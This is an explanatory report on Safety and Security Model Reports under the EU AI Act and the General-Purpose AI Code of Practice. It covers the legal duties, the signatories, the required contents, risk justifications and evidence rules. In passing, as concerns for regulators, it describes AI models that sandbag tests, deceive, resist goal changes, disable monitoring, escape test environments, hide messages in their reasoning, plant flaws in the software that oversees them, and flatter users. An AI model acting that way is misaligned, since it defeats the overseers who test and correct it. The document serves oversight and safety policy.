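# Safety and Security Model Reports under the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI

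## What is a Safety and Security Model Report, and who files one?

A Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report) is a document in which the developer of a highly capable AI model describes the model, sets out the large-scale risks it poses, and explains why the developer judges those risks acceptable. The developer sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the companies behind general-purpose AI models. Companies commit to filing these reports by signing the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document from July 2025 that sets out one way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

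The promise is in Commitment 7 of that chapter, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. Signatories commit to creating the report before they place a model on the market, keeping it up to date and giving the AI Office access to it. Most of the commitment concerns the report's contents: the model's design and intended behaviour, the reasons for going ahead with it, and the test results and safeguards behind those reasons. In the legal sense used here, a company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU, even if it is free.

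Companies under the same rules produce other documents that are easy to confuse with the Model Report. The Safety and Security Framework (Framework) describes how a signatory assesses and limits risk across all its models, while a Model Report covers a particular model. The Model Documentation Form belongs to the Code's transparency chapter, applies to general-purpose models of any capability level, and goes to the AI Office only when the Office asks for it. Companies file a serious incident report after a model has been involved in an event such as a death or a grave disruption of critical infrastructure.

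### The AI Act and the systemic-risk class

The binding law is the AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Its rules for models apply to the "provider", the company that develops a model (or has it developed) and places it on the EU market under its own name. The rules apply wherever the company is based, including in the United States or China.

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The Commission's working definition, given in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, is a model that can generate language and whose training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Every provider of such a model must prepare technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the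 training data.

The Act also defines a smaller class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Systemic risk means a risk, specific to the most capable models, of large-scale harm across the EU market. The Commission's examples include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that Article 51 puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the working threshold for general-purpose models.

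A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider can challenge the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it. The Commission then accepts or rejects this argument. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk when nobody has notified it, and it must publish a list of models with systemic risk.

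The threshold largely determines how many companies will ever owe a Model Report. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes alongside the text, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk rules. They warned that 10^25 might soon stop distinguishing the most advanced models, since by some estimates hundreds of models will exceed it within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the figure, add tests based on capability, or make the presumption quick to contest. The Commission can change the threshold, but the figure in the Act was still 10^25 after the amendments of July 2026.

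Article 55(1) places four duties on providers of models in this class, on top of the general paperwork:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing, releasing or using the model;
- to track, document and report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, without undue delay;
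- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 does not mention a Model Report. It requires a provider to send in information unprompted only about serious incidents. For everything else, the Act relies on Article 53, under which a provider draws up technical documentation, including test results, and keeps it ready for the AI Office "upon request". Commitment 7 of the Code turns this into a report that a signatory files unasked, around the time of release, setting out its own case for the model's safety. This is a considerable change for the regulator, because an authority that depends on requests has to know which model to ask about and what to ask, and it will often learn of a problem only after release.

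The Act gives the drafters some basis for this. Under Article 56, on codes of practice, the AI Office must aim for participants to report regularly on how they carry out their commitments and with what results. But that instruction to the AI Office concerns what codes should contain, and it places no duty on a provider that stays outside the Code.

### How the Code came about, and its legal weight

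The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, which lasted nine months. Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that nearly 1,000 participants took part. One working group handled transparency and copyright, and three handled safety and security. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), issued in March, the chairs focused on simplifying the structure, clarifying the text and adding missing detail. They then invited one more round of feedback before the final version.

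The Act set 2 May 2025 as the deadline for the codes, but the final text appeared ten weeks late, on 10 July. If there had been no adequate code by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have written binding common rules itself. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the Commission confirmed the Code as an official compliance tool on 1 August.

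Signing the Code does not give a company a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators would assume that it complies with the Act because it follows the Code. Article 55(2) lets providers "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request) is available, but it attaches the presumption only to the standard. The EU legislature made this explicit in Recital 41 of the 2026 amendments, which states that codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity" (official text on EUR-Lex). The Code's own statement of objectives, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, also states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Summaries differ on this point, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,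 describes the Code as offering the presumption.

The same amendments removed the Commission's power to approve a code by formal legal act. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes the result. Providers may rely on a code that passes. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have both confirmed that this Code is adequate.

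Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but not immunity. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promises signatories less administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance some other way. Bertuzzi reported that signatories were also expected to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. However, a company that files flawless Model Reports could still breach Article 55 if its testing or security falls short.

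### Who has signed, and what the others must show

The European Commission's public list, as of September 2026, has 21 names. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other fourteen are Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, AI Studio Delta, Pleias, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, LINAGORA, Dweve and Open Hippo. The list was longer at the start, when Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted about 26 companies. At least one name on an earlier version of the Commission's page, Accexible, is no longer listed.

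A company on the list files Model Reports only if it has signed the safety chapter and has a model in the systemic-risk class. The list does not show which of the 21 companies signed which chapters. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies with no such model and no plans for one may sign the safety chapter but need not. The likely filers are therefore a small subset of the list. In July 2025, the chairs' examples of the most advanced models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

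xAI, the developer of Grok, is a special case. It signed the safety chapter and nothing else. The company backed the part of the Code that "promotes AI safety" but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", in a statement that The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes. xAI has thus promised the AI Office Model Reports, while for transparency and copyright it has to prove compliance by its own route.

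CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect* reports that Meta refused to sign any of the Code, arguing that the rules stifle innovation. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either. Refusing to sign does not remove the four duties, which come from the Act and bind any provider of a model that poses systemic risk. The Act spares providers of freely licensed open models some of the paperwork, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

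Under Article 55(2), a provider that has not signed the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". The Act provides no template, so a non-signatory could submit something very like a Model Report or quite different evidence, as long as it satisfies the Commission on evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. In practice, the Code may well become the standard for non-signatories too. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the AI Office, discusses the requests sent on 24 August 2026. He infers from them that the Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right, a company that declines to file Model Reports can expect to answer many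 of the same questions later, in a format the AI Office chooses.

### When the duties start

The duties for general-purpose models, including the four in Article 55, have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement began on that day.

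Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into line with the Act. This later deadline applies to the three models that the chairs singled out in July 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro), which were already on sale, but not to their successors.

None of these dates changed in 2026. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 or the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed a large part of the AI Act, namely the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those rules now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Articles 111 and 113 of the Act set the dates, and the new law amends other paragraphs of those articles but not the ones on general-purpose models.

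### Joint reports and smaller firms

A signatory normally writes one Model Report for each model. It may cover several models in a single report if the risk assessment and safeguards for one of them "cannot be understood without reference to the other model(s)". This would plausibly apply to a model family in which the small model's safety case rests on tests of the large one. Convenience alone does not justify a combined report, but a signatory may avoid repetition by referring to information it has already given the AI Office in other reports or notifications.

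Small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-cap enterprises, the next size up in EU law, may give less detail, but only as far as their size and capacity make necessary. This allowance comes from Article 56 of the Act, which requires reporting commitments to reflect differences between participants. The Code's recitals also raise the possibility of exempting such firms from some reporting altogether, but Commitment 7 contains no such exemption, so a small signatory with a model in the systemic-risk class still has to file. Few such companies are likely to have one, because training a model with more than 10^25 operations is so expensive.

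## What must the report say about the model and the decision to release it?

Five measures under Commitment 7 set out what a Model Report must contain. Measures 7.1, 7.2 and 7.5 cover the model, the decision to release it and the model's effect on risks elsewhere, while Measures 7.3 and 7.4 cover the supporting evidence.

### The model, its uses and its versions

Under Measure 7.1, a signatory describes at a high level the model's architecture, its training method and data, and its capabilities, propensities and affordances. A propensity is a tendency of the model, such as deceiving users or resisting changes to its goals. An affordance is something in the model's set-up that extends what it can do, such as access to software tools or extra computing power. An appendix to the Code, in the text the Future of Life Institute publishes, lists fourteen capabilities that can give rise to systemic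 risk, including long-horizon planning, evading human oversight and automating AI research. Measure 7.1 does not require a signatory to go through that list, but a report that omitted several items would invite questions.

The company must also explain how the model differs from the others it has put on the market. This may be the most useful part of the description for the AI Office. For example, if the new model differs from its predecessor mainly in having had far more training on programming tasks, officials know to read the cyber-offence tests first. The explanation can be fairly short because Measure 10.1 separately requires signatories to keep a detailed description of the architecture, which the AI Office can request.

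The report must also describe how people have used the model so far and how the company expects them to use it. This includes use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. If a model graded its successor's safety tests, or wrote the software that monitors the successor, those checks are only as trustworthy as the older model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, includes a similar scenario. In it, an AI company has handed much of its research to a model, which also wrote most of the software that is supposed to oversee it. The model can then plant hidden flaws in the products that businesses and governments buy. An honest description of how the model is used would reveal this arrangement, which a test score would not.

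According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office and signatories discussed in July 2026 how data on models' real-world use and behaviour could complement tests done before release. Since companies have to describe both past and expected use, the Office can compare the use forecast in one report with the actual use described in the next.

Companies must also list the versions of the model that are on the market or in use, and explain how their safeguards and risks differ. The AI Office could learn from this comparison that a cheaper version lacks a filter on which the case for the main version depends. The Code's glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself, so the list should include, for example, a version without refusal training that only the company's own researchers use.

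### The specification of intended behaviour

The last item in Measure 7.1 is a specification of how the company intends the model to operate. It consists of the principles the model should follow, how it should rank different kinds of principles and instructions, the topics it should refuse, and the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a user starts typing). Some companies already publish documents of this type, including OpenAI (the Model Spec) and Anthropic (Claude's Constitution).

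The Code does not say how detailed the principles must be, which conflicts between them a company must settle, or which system prompt to supply when one model runs in several products. In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, Chan (2026) bases his answers on the specification's purpose, which he argues is to help the AI Office judge whether the company's safeguards suit the model's risks. A specification can itself be a safeguard, since some companies train their models on it. It also provides a baseline for spotting faults. For example, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after the model began flattering users, which conflicted with the behaviour OpenAI intended.

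Chan derives four requirements from this purpose. The first is completeness, which means the specification must include every intended behaviour that significantly affects systemic risk. An earlier version of Claude's Constitution contained no principles on how independently the model should act, although this is directly relevant to loss of control. The AI Office can look for such gaps by comparing the specification with the company's other statements. A company that advertises a model's ability to work alone for hours evidently has intentions about autonomy, and one that tests for flattery presumably wants to avoid it.

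The principles must also be detailed enough to settle risky cases. "Do not comply with requests for obtaining chemical weapons" leaves open whether the model may explain in general terms how such weapons work, which could help an attacker but also a student or a defender. Published documents vary in how much detail they give. OpenAI gives descriptions, examples and exceptions for each of its principles. The system prompt for xAI's Grok 4 chatbot lists forbidden activities, such as ransomware attacks, but gives no examples. The earlier Constitution told the model to encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood" but did not elaborate. The current version explains its principles at much greater length.

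The brief is more lenient on ranking. OpenAI's document has more than 30 principles, which Chan says makes more than 800 potential conflicts between pairs. (Thirty principles form 435 distinct pairs, so he seems to count each pair twice.) Either way, no company could reasonably write a rule for every conflict, and he concludes that the Code requires rules only for those that could significantly affect systemic risk. Examples include a conflict between honesty and withholding dangerous information, and a web page with hidden text instructing the model to disobey its user. OpenAI deals with many conflicts at once with a chain of command that ranks the sources of instructions.

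The published record is least complete on system prompts. As of March 2026, xAI had published prompts for Grok 4's chatbot, its assistant on X and its API (the interface through which other companies' software uses the model). Anthropic had published them for its web and phone apps but not for its API, presumably because the API adds no prompt. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published none. Chan argues that a signatory must supply the prompts for all of its own products, but not those that its customers write. The Code's wording, "the system prompt", supports him less here than elsewhere, but his practical argument is good. Grok 4's chat prompt, unlike its API prompt, told the model to take a non-partisan view when a user demanded a one-sided answer to a political question. An official who saw only one of these prompts would misjudge the safeguards against manipulation. If the AI Office rejects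 Chan's reading, it can probably still obtain the prompts under Measure 10.1, as part of the description of how the model fits into the company's products.

A company can also easily change a prompt after filing it. The brief suggests that the AI Office ask whether the filed prompts are current, compare them with prompts that outsiders have extracted from the products, and request the company's procedures against unauthorised edits.

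None of these gaps in public documents breaches the Code. Companies send the specification to the AI Office, and could file a complete one while publishing little. The gaps do suggest how much some companies still had to write, or at least to give to the Office.

### Why the company judges the risk acceptable

Measure 7.2 requires the report to include "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". Under Commitment 4, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has judged those risks acceptable, so this justification is the report's central argument.

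The company sets the standard for "acceptable" risk in its own Framework, and the Code does not fix a limit. The Framework defines tiers of risk, which must be measurable and based on what the model can do. For each risk, at least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. Tiers are compulsory for the four risks named in the Code, which match the Commission's examples of systemic risk and range from chemical and biological incidents to harmful manipulation. For other risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. In the Model Report, the company applies these criteria to one model and must justify why each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

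These tiers are based on capability, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that such criteria suit some risks poorly because a model's performance does not reveal them. A tendency to deceive is a plausible example. The Code lets companies account for such risks by adding propensities and risk estimates to their tiers, but does not require them to.

A tier can also obscure how much risk a company is willing to take. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a framework whose biological threshold is a model that enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon. The threshold implicitly limits risk, but it does not indicate how likely an attack is or how many people it might kill. The review recommends that companies state the maximum risk they will accept, ideally in terms of probability and severity. A Model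 Report that states only that "the model has not reached the tier" also omits this information.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) illustrates what a company could add. It estimates how much AI raises the expected harm from cyberattacks and how much of the increase comes from each cause, such as attackers succeeding more often or doing more damage when they succeed. The paper presents its figures as a first attempt that others should criticise and improve. Even rough figures would let the AI Office see which assumption a company's conclusion depends on most.

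Many developers justify a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds to some baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that they choose different baselines. If the baseline is whatever rival models can already do, each release may seem to add little risk even as the total keeps growing. An official reading such a justification would want to know what the baseline is and whether the company used the same one last time.

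The justification must include details of the safety margin, the allowance for error and change. The Code lists three things that the margin has to take into account:

- the source of the risk may grow, for example because the model's capabilities improve after the assessment;
- the assessment may be wrong, for example because the testers did not bring out the most the model can do;
- the safeguards may fail, because someone gets round them or switches them off.

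The Code requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk but does not specify its size. It also does not prescribe a form for the argument. One option is a safety case, a structured argument that links a claim about safety to the evidence for it. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) sets one out for advanced AI that runs from a top-level goal through subgoals to the evidence for each, and stresses that a safety case needs attention throughout a system's life.

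### What would change the company's mind, and who influenced the decision

The company must also list "the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification [...] would no longer hold". This may be the most valuable item in the report, because the company commits in advance to what would change its mind. A company earning money from a model has an incentive to interpret bad news as consistent with its original judgement. That is much harder to do if its own report listed the same news as a reason to reconsider. The occurrence of a listed condition is also a ground for updating the report.

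How useful the failure conditions are depends on how the company words them. An outsider can check a score on a named test, but "if the risk increases materially" commits the company to almost nothing. The Code requires tiers to be measurable but does not require this of failure conditions, so a company can word them vaguely. Under Measure 4.2, though, a company that can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable must take steps to keep them acceptable before it releases the model, so it cannot simply list a condition that it expects to occur next month and release the model anyway.

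Finally, Measure 7.2 requires the company to explain how it decided to proceed, including whether outside input informed the decision. The Framework describes whether governments and other outsiders can influence such decisions, and by what process. The Model Report states whether they influenced this one, and whether and how independent evaluators' findings did. The AI Office could learn, for instance, that a government had asked for a delay, or that the evaluators' results arrived after the company had already decided.

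METR outlines a review process that would suit such an account. Internal and external teams review the proposed decision with at least as much information and time as the model's testers had. They pass their conclusions to the body that oversees risk, which can demand more tests before it decides. The Code does not require a process this elaborate, and it does not let outsiders veto the decision.

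### A worked example: cyber offence

Suppose a company is about to release a model that is good at hacking. It might weakly justify the release by arguing that the risk is low because the model performs well below top human experts on cyber tests, it refuses harmful requests, and comparable models are already on sale. Even if all of this were true, the AI Office could not check the conclusion. The company doesn't say how far below the experts the model performs, or at what level it would stop. It assumes that the comparable models are safe, and no event after release would prove the justification wrong.

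For a stronger version, the company could borrow the two cyber tiers in METR's template. A model reaches the lower tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, and the upper tier when it does so at challenges that would take 40 hours. For the lower tier, the template calls for strong protection against theft of the model, identity checks on users who want advanced cyber capabilities, monitoring for criminal use, and filters on inputs and outputs. The remaining figures here are invented.

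- The company states that the model has reached the eight-hour tier, that the safeguards for that tier are in place, and that it would not release a model at the 40-hour tier.
- After the testers have done their best to bring out its abilities, the model solves half of the challenges that take an expert 14 hours. Statistical uncertainty puts the true figure between 10 and 20 hours.
- As a margin, the company takes the upper figure and multiplies it by 1.5, because outside users got up to 1.3 times as much out of its previous models with better tools. The result is 30 hours, which is still below 40.
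- The justification fails if a credible new test raises the upper figure above 26 hours. At that point the same margin would take it to about 40.
- The justification also fails if someone finds a way to get more than 5% of a fixed set of harmful requests past the filters and the company cannot stop it within three days.

The AI Office can now dispute particular numbers, for example by asking whether 1.5 is enough for a model that gains more from extra computing power than its predecessors. It might also ask how far the company relies on its filters, since METR points out that attackers can rephrase a harmful request or split it into innocent-looking parts across several models. Monitoring may also lead to a ban only after the damage is done.

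Even this version covers only part of the risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) distinguishes between "uplift", where a model helps a human attacker, and "autonomy", where it carries out an attack from start to finish. Both tiers above measure autonomy. A full justification would need another tier for uplift, based perhaps on how much faster moderately skilled testers break into a practice network with the model's help. The template also warns that there is no clear way to translate test scores into real-world harm, so a model could stay under 40 hours and still do serious damage.

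### Changes to the wider risk landscape

A new model can matter to regulators even when its own risks are acceptable, because of what it shows about later models. Measure 7.5 therefore requires information that helps the AI Office understand whether the model's development, release or use materially changes the "systemic risk landscape", meaning the general conditions under which companies assess and limit systemic risks. The Code gives four examples.

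One is a scaling law that suggests a new way of improving models. A scaling law is a regular relationship between performance and something the developer can vary, such as model size or computing power. If a company finds that hacking skill rises predictably with the time a model spends on each answer, the AI Office can use that finding to judge how fast other companies' models could become dangerous too.

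Another is a new architecture that makes models much more capable or greatly reduces the compute needed to train them. This matters for the AI Act because a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations might then match models above that threshold without triggering the presumption of systemic risk. The Code also mentions techniques that make distributed training more practical. Spreading a training run over many sites could let more groups train large models and make the runs harder for authorities to notice.

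The remaining example concerns safeguards, and the Code illustrates it with model reasoning that has become harder for humans to read. Many models write out their reasoning (the "chain of thought") before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. This monitoring catches less if the reasoning becomes less legible. METR's template lists warning signs that a company could report under this heading: hidden messages in the reasoning, training that gave the model an incentive to conceal information there, and new designs that make the reasoning hard to monitor. It also advises against training the reasoning to look well-behaved, since the text may then stop reflecting what the model is doing. A company with any of this to report should review its justification under Measure 7.2 if that relied on reading the model's reasoning.

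All four are examples, and the company is the first to judge what counts as material. It has a commercial reason to say little, since a new architecture or training technique may be its most valuable secret. But the AI Office receives reports from competing companies, so if several report that their models' reasoning is getting harder to follow, the Office could recognise an industry-wide problem before any one company does.

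## What evidence must the report contain?

The evidence behind a company's decision to release a model will probably fill most of its Model Report. Measure 7.3 covers the risks the company identified, the tests it ran, its safeguards, its security and its plans for the next six months. Measure 7.4 covers reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers.

### The four risks in every report

The Code names four "specified systemic risks" that a signatory must identify and analyse for its models, even if it thinks them remote. An appendix, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, defines them:

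- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.** The model might enable attacks or accidents, for example by letting less skilled people make such weapons or by making the weapons more destructive.
- **Loss of control.** People might lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, perhaps because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
- **Cyber offence.** The model might enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure, for example by finding software flaws automatically.
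- **Harmful manipulation.** The model might help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

The chemical and biological risk includes accidents, so a report is incomplete if the company tested only whether its model would help a terrorist. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* observes that assessments have largely concentrated on deliberate misuse. It predicts that AI will bring more people into advanced biological work, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that mean no harm but lack safety procedures.

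A test made of single questions would miss much manipulation, because the definition stresses conversations of many turns, in which people may not notice the influence. Companies seem unsure how to handle this. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, the AI Office's taskforce of signatories spent part of its third meeting on how to identify manipulation scenarios.

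### How other risks get onto the list

Beyond these four, each company draws up its own list of candidate risks, starting from risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to democratic processes, concentration of power, harm to non-human welfare, and child sexual abuse material. The company must also consider what it knows about similar models, past incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the Act's panel of independent scientific experts.

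A candidate risk counts as systemic if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through products built on the model. Other features strengthen the case, such as harm that is irreversible or happens too fast for anyone to respond. If a model sometimes repeats personal data from its training set, the company could reasonably leave this off its list of systemic risks, because much weaker models do it too. The company would find it harder to justify leaving out the privacy risk if the model could find and combine private information about millions of people on its own.

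The company must describe this process in the Model Report. The Code does not expressly require it to list the candidate risks it rejected, but a careful company would do so and give reasons. Otherwise, officials cannot tell whether the company considered and dismissed a risk or never thought of it.

### From scenarios to estimates

For every risk on the list, the company develops scenarios in which the harm could occur. It then uses risk modelling to trace the steps from the model to the harm. For a biological attack, the steps might be choosing a pathogen, obtaining it, growing it and releasing it. The company would work out how much the model helps at each step and where a safeguard could interrupt the sequence. The report includes the results and the company's assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other software. For instance, the conclusion could depend entirely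 on an assumption that no customer will connect the model to automated laboratory equipment.

The company must also estimate the probability and severity of the harm and justify the estimate. Under the Code, the estimate may be in almost any adequate format, including a single word such as "moderate", a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high impact", or figures, such as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros.

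This freedom is understandable, since nobody has good data on AI-enabled catastrophes, but it lets a company say very little. "Unlikely" could mean an annual chance of one in ten or one in ten thousand. If the harm were €1 billion, the expected annual loss would be €100 million in the first case and €100,000 in the second. An official who receives only the word "unlikely" would have to ask the company which it meant.

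### Test results

The company must supply all model evaluation results that are relevant to understanding the risks. It is the first to judge which results are relevant, but if it ran ten relevant biology tests, it cannot submit only the seven with reassuring scores. The Code accepts many kinds of test, including question sets, practical tasks, attempts to break the safeguards, and studies that measure how much the model helps human attackers. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to look for behaviour that nobody predicted.

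The company must give the AI Office the context it needs to interpret a test score. Suppose a model gets 40% on a test about fixing failed virus experiments. The company has to describe the questions, who or what graded the answers, and whether the test was multiple-choice, because guessing among four options would already yield 25%. It must also compare the score with other versions of the model, with other test settings and, where that makes sense, with human performance. A score of 40% is much more alarming if expert virologists average 30% on the same questions than if they average 90%.

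The company must also describe its elicitation, the technical work done to bring out the most the model can do. Testers can give a model more computing time for each answer, better tools or extra training on the task. Under the Code, they should at least match the skill of the attackers in the company's own scenarios and the conditions in which customers will use the model. If a criminal group in one of those scenarios could retrain the model, a test that uses only ordinary prompts understates the risk. Testers must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms.

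Evaluations have to meet three standards of rigour. A test has internal validity if its result is accurate in the test setting, and external validity if the result is a good guide to behaviour elsewhere. It is reproducible if others can get the same result. Meeting one standard can make another harder to meet. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, an in-house test in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a biological hypothesis. For this test, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model is unlikely to have seen unpublished results in training, which helps internal validity, but other researchers cannot repeat the test unless OpenAI shares the data.

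Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model got 15 of 21 yes-or-no questions right, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 86%. The Code mentions sample size and statistical significance as ways to show internal validity, so a company that reports only the score can expect to be asked about them.

Finally, the report must describe the access and resources that the company's testers and any outside evaluators had. Under the Code, testers should get, as appropriate, the model's written reasoning, its internal computations and a version with as few safeguards as possible. They also need enough staff and computing power to notice when a software bug or a refusal has lowered a score. The Code sets out at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. A low score from a team that had three days and a heavily filtered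 model is weak evidence of safety. The company may have outside evaluators send details of their access directly to the AI Office when it submits the report. That seems better, since evaluators know best what they asked for and did not get.

A company can skip some of this testing if it shows that its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The report must then justify the comparison.

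### The model with and without its safeguards

The company must compare the risk from the model when its safety and security measures are in place with the risk when the model is fully elicited. The Code does not explicitly say that the fully elicited model should have no safeguards, but its testing rules suggest this by mentioning a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests.

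Comparing results with and without safeguards shows how much the company's argument depends on them. Suppose two hypothetical models, with safeguards in place, each give useful help with 2% of a set of dangerous biology requests. Without safeguards, one helps with 5% and the other with 70%. The first can apparently give an attacker little useful information, so a successful attack on its filters would matter relatively little. The second can give a great deal, and the company is relying on filters and refusal training to prevent it. A report with only the 2% figures would make the models look equally safe.

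The second company must also provide more evidence about its safeguards. The more its decision to release the model depends on particular safeguards, the more testing of them the Code requires, including tests under attack, such as attempts to trick the model or retrain it. The company has to compare risks, so a pair of test scores is not quite enough. It should explain what the gap between the scores would mean in practice, for example how many more people could complete a dangerous project if someone stole the model.

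### The five-sample rule

For each relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs. A sample may be a question with the model's answer, or a record of the steps the model took in a longer task (a "trajectory"). The stated purpose is to let the AI Office interpret the results independently.

Five samples are enough to catch common problems. If the model refused to attempt 30% of the questions in a hacking test and the grading software marked each refusal as a failure, the score would understate what the model can do. Five samples would have an 83% chance of including at least one refusal, and an official who saw one could ask how many more there were. Reading a few samples also gives a sense of how hard the questions are and whether the grading is sensible.

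Five random samples will often miss a rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in a proportion *p* of outputs, the chance that all five samples lack it is (1 − *p*)^5, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^5. For a behaviour in 10% of outputs, that is about 41%. The same reasoning gives the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance of seeing it in five samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
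|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 outputs | 97% | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 41% | 29 |
| 1 in 20 | 23% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 2,995 |

If a behaviour appears in none of five samples, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that it occurs in less than about 45% of outputs. This is a serious limitation for loss of control, because a model that tried to disable its monitoring once in a hundred tasks would be a major concern.

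Samples from several evaluations can together reveal a rare behaviour. A company with 40 relevant evaluations would supply at least 200 samples, and a behaviour that occurred in 1% of outputs in every evaluation would have about an 87% chance of appearing at least once. But if the behaviour occurred only in one kind of test, such as long programming tasks, samples from the other tests would not reveal it.

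Two further rules partly make up for the small number of random samples. One requires the company to supply any trajectories that materially inform the understanding of a risk, even if the random draw missed them. If a model tried to escape its test environment in three runs out of a thousand, five random samples would include one of those runs only about 1.5% of the time, but the company would have to supply them anyway. This works only if someone noticed them, and a company that runs thousands of tests but reads few of the records could honestly report that it has nothing to add.

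The AI Office can also ask for more samples afterwards, and the company must then provide "a sufficiently large number", which the Code does not define. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, the Office needs roughly three divided by the behaviour's rate, or about 300 samples for a rate of 1%. This assumes the samples are independent. Three hundred answers to the same question would reveal little about how the model responds to other questions.

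The date when the company collected the samples also matters. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes how SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological threats, regularly tests AI models with a set of 542 biology prompts. SecureBio had already found that a model may respond differently to the same prompts on different days. In the latest results, covering a month from early October, most models' scores stayed fairly flat, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. Samples from October would have given a misleading picture of that model's refusals a few weeks later. The Code does not require a date on each sample, although adding one would be easy.

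### Safeguards and their known limits

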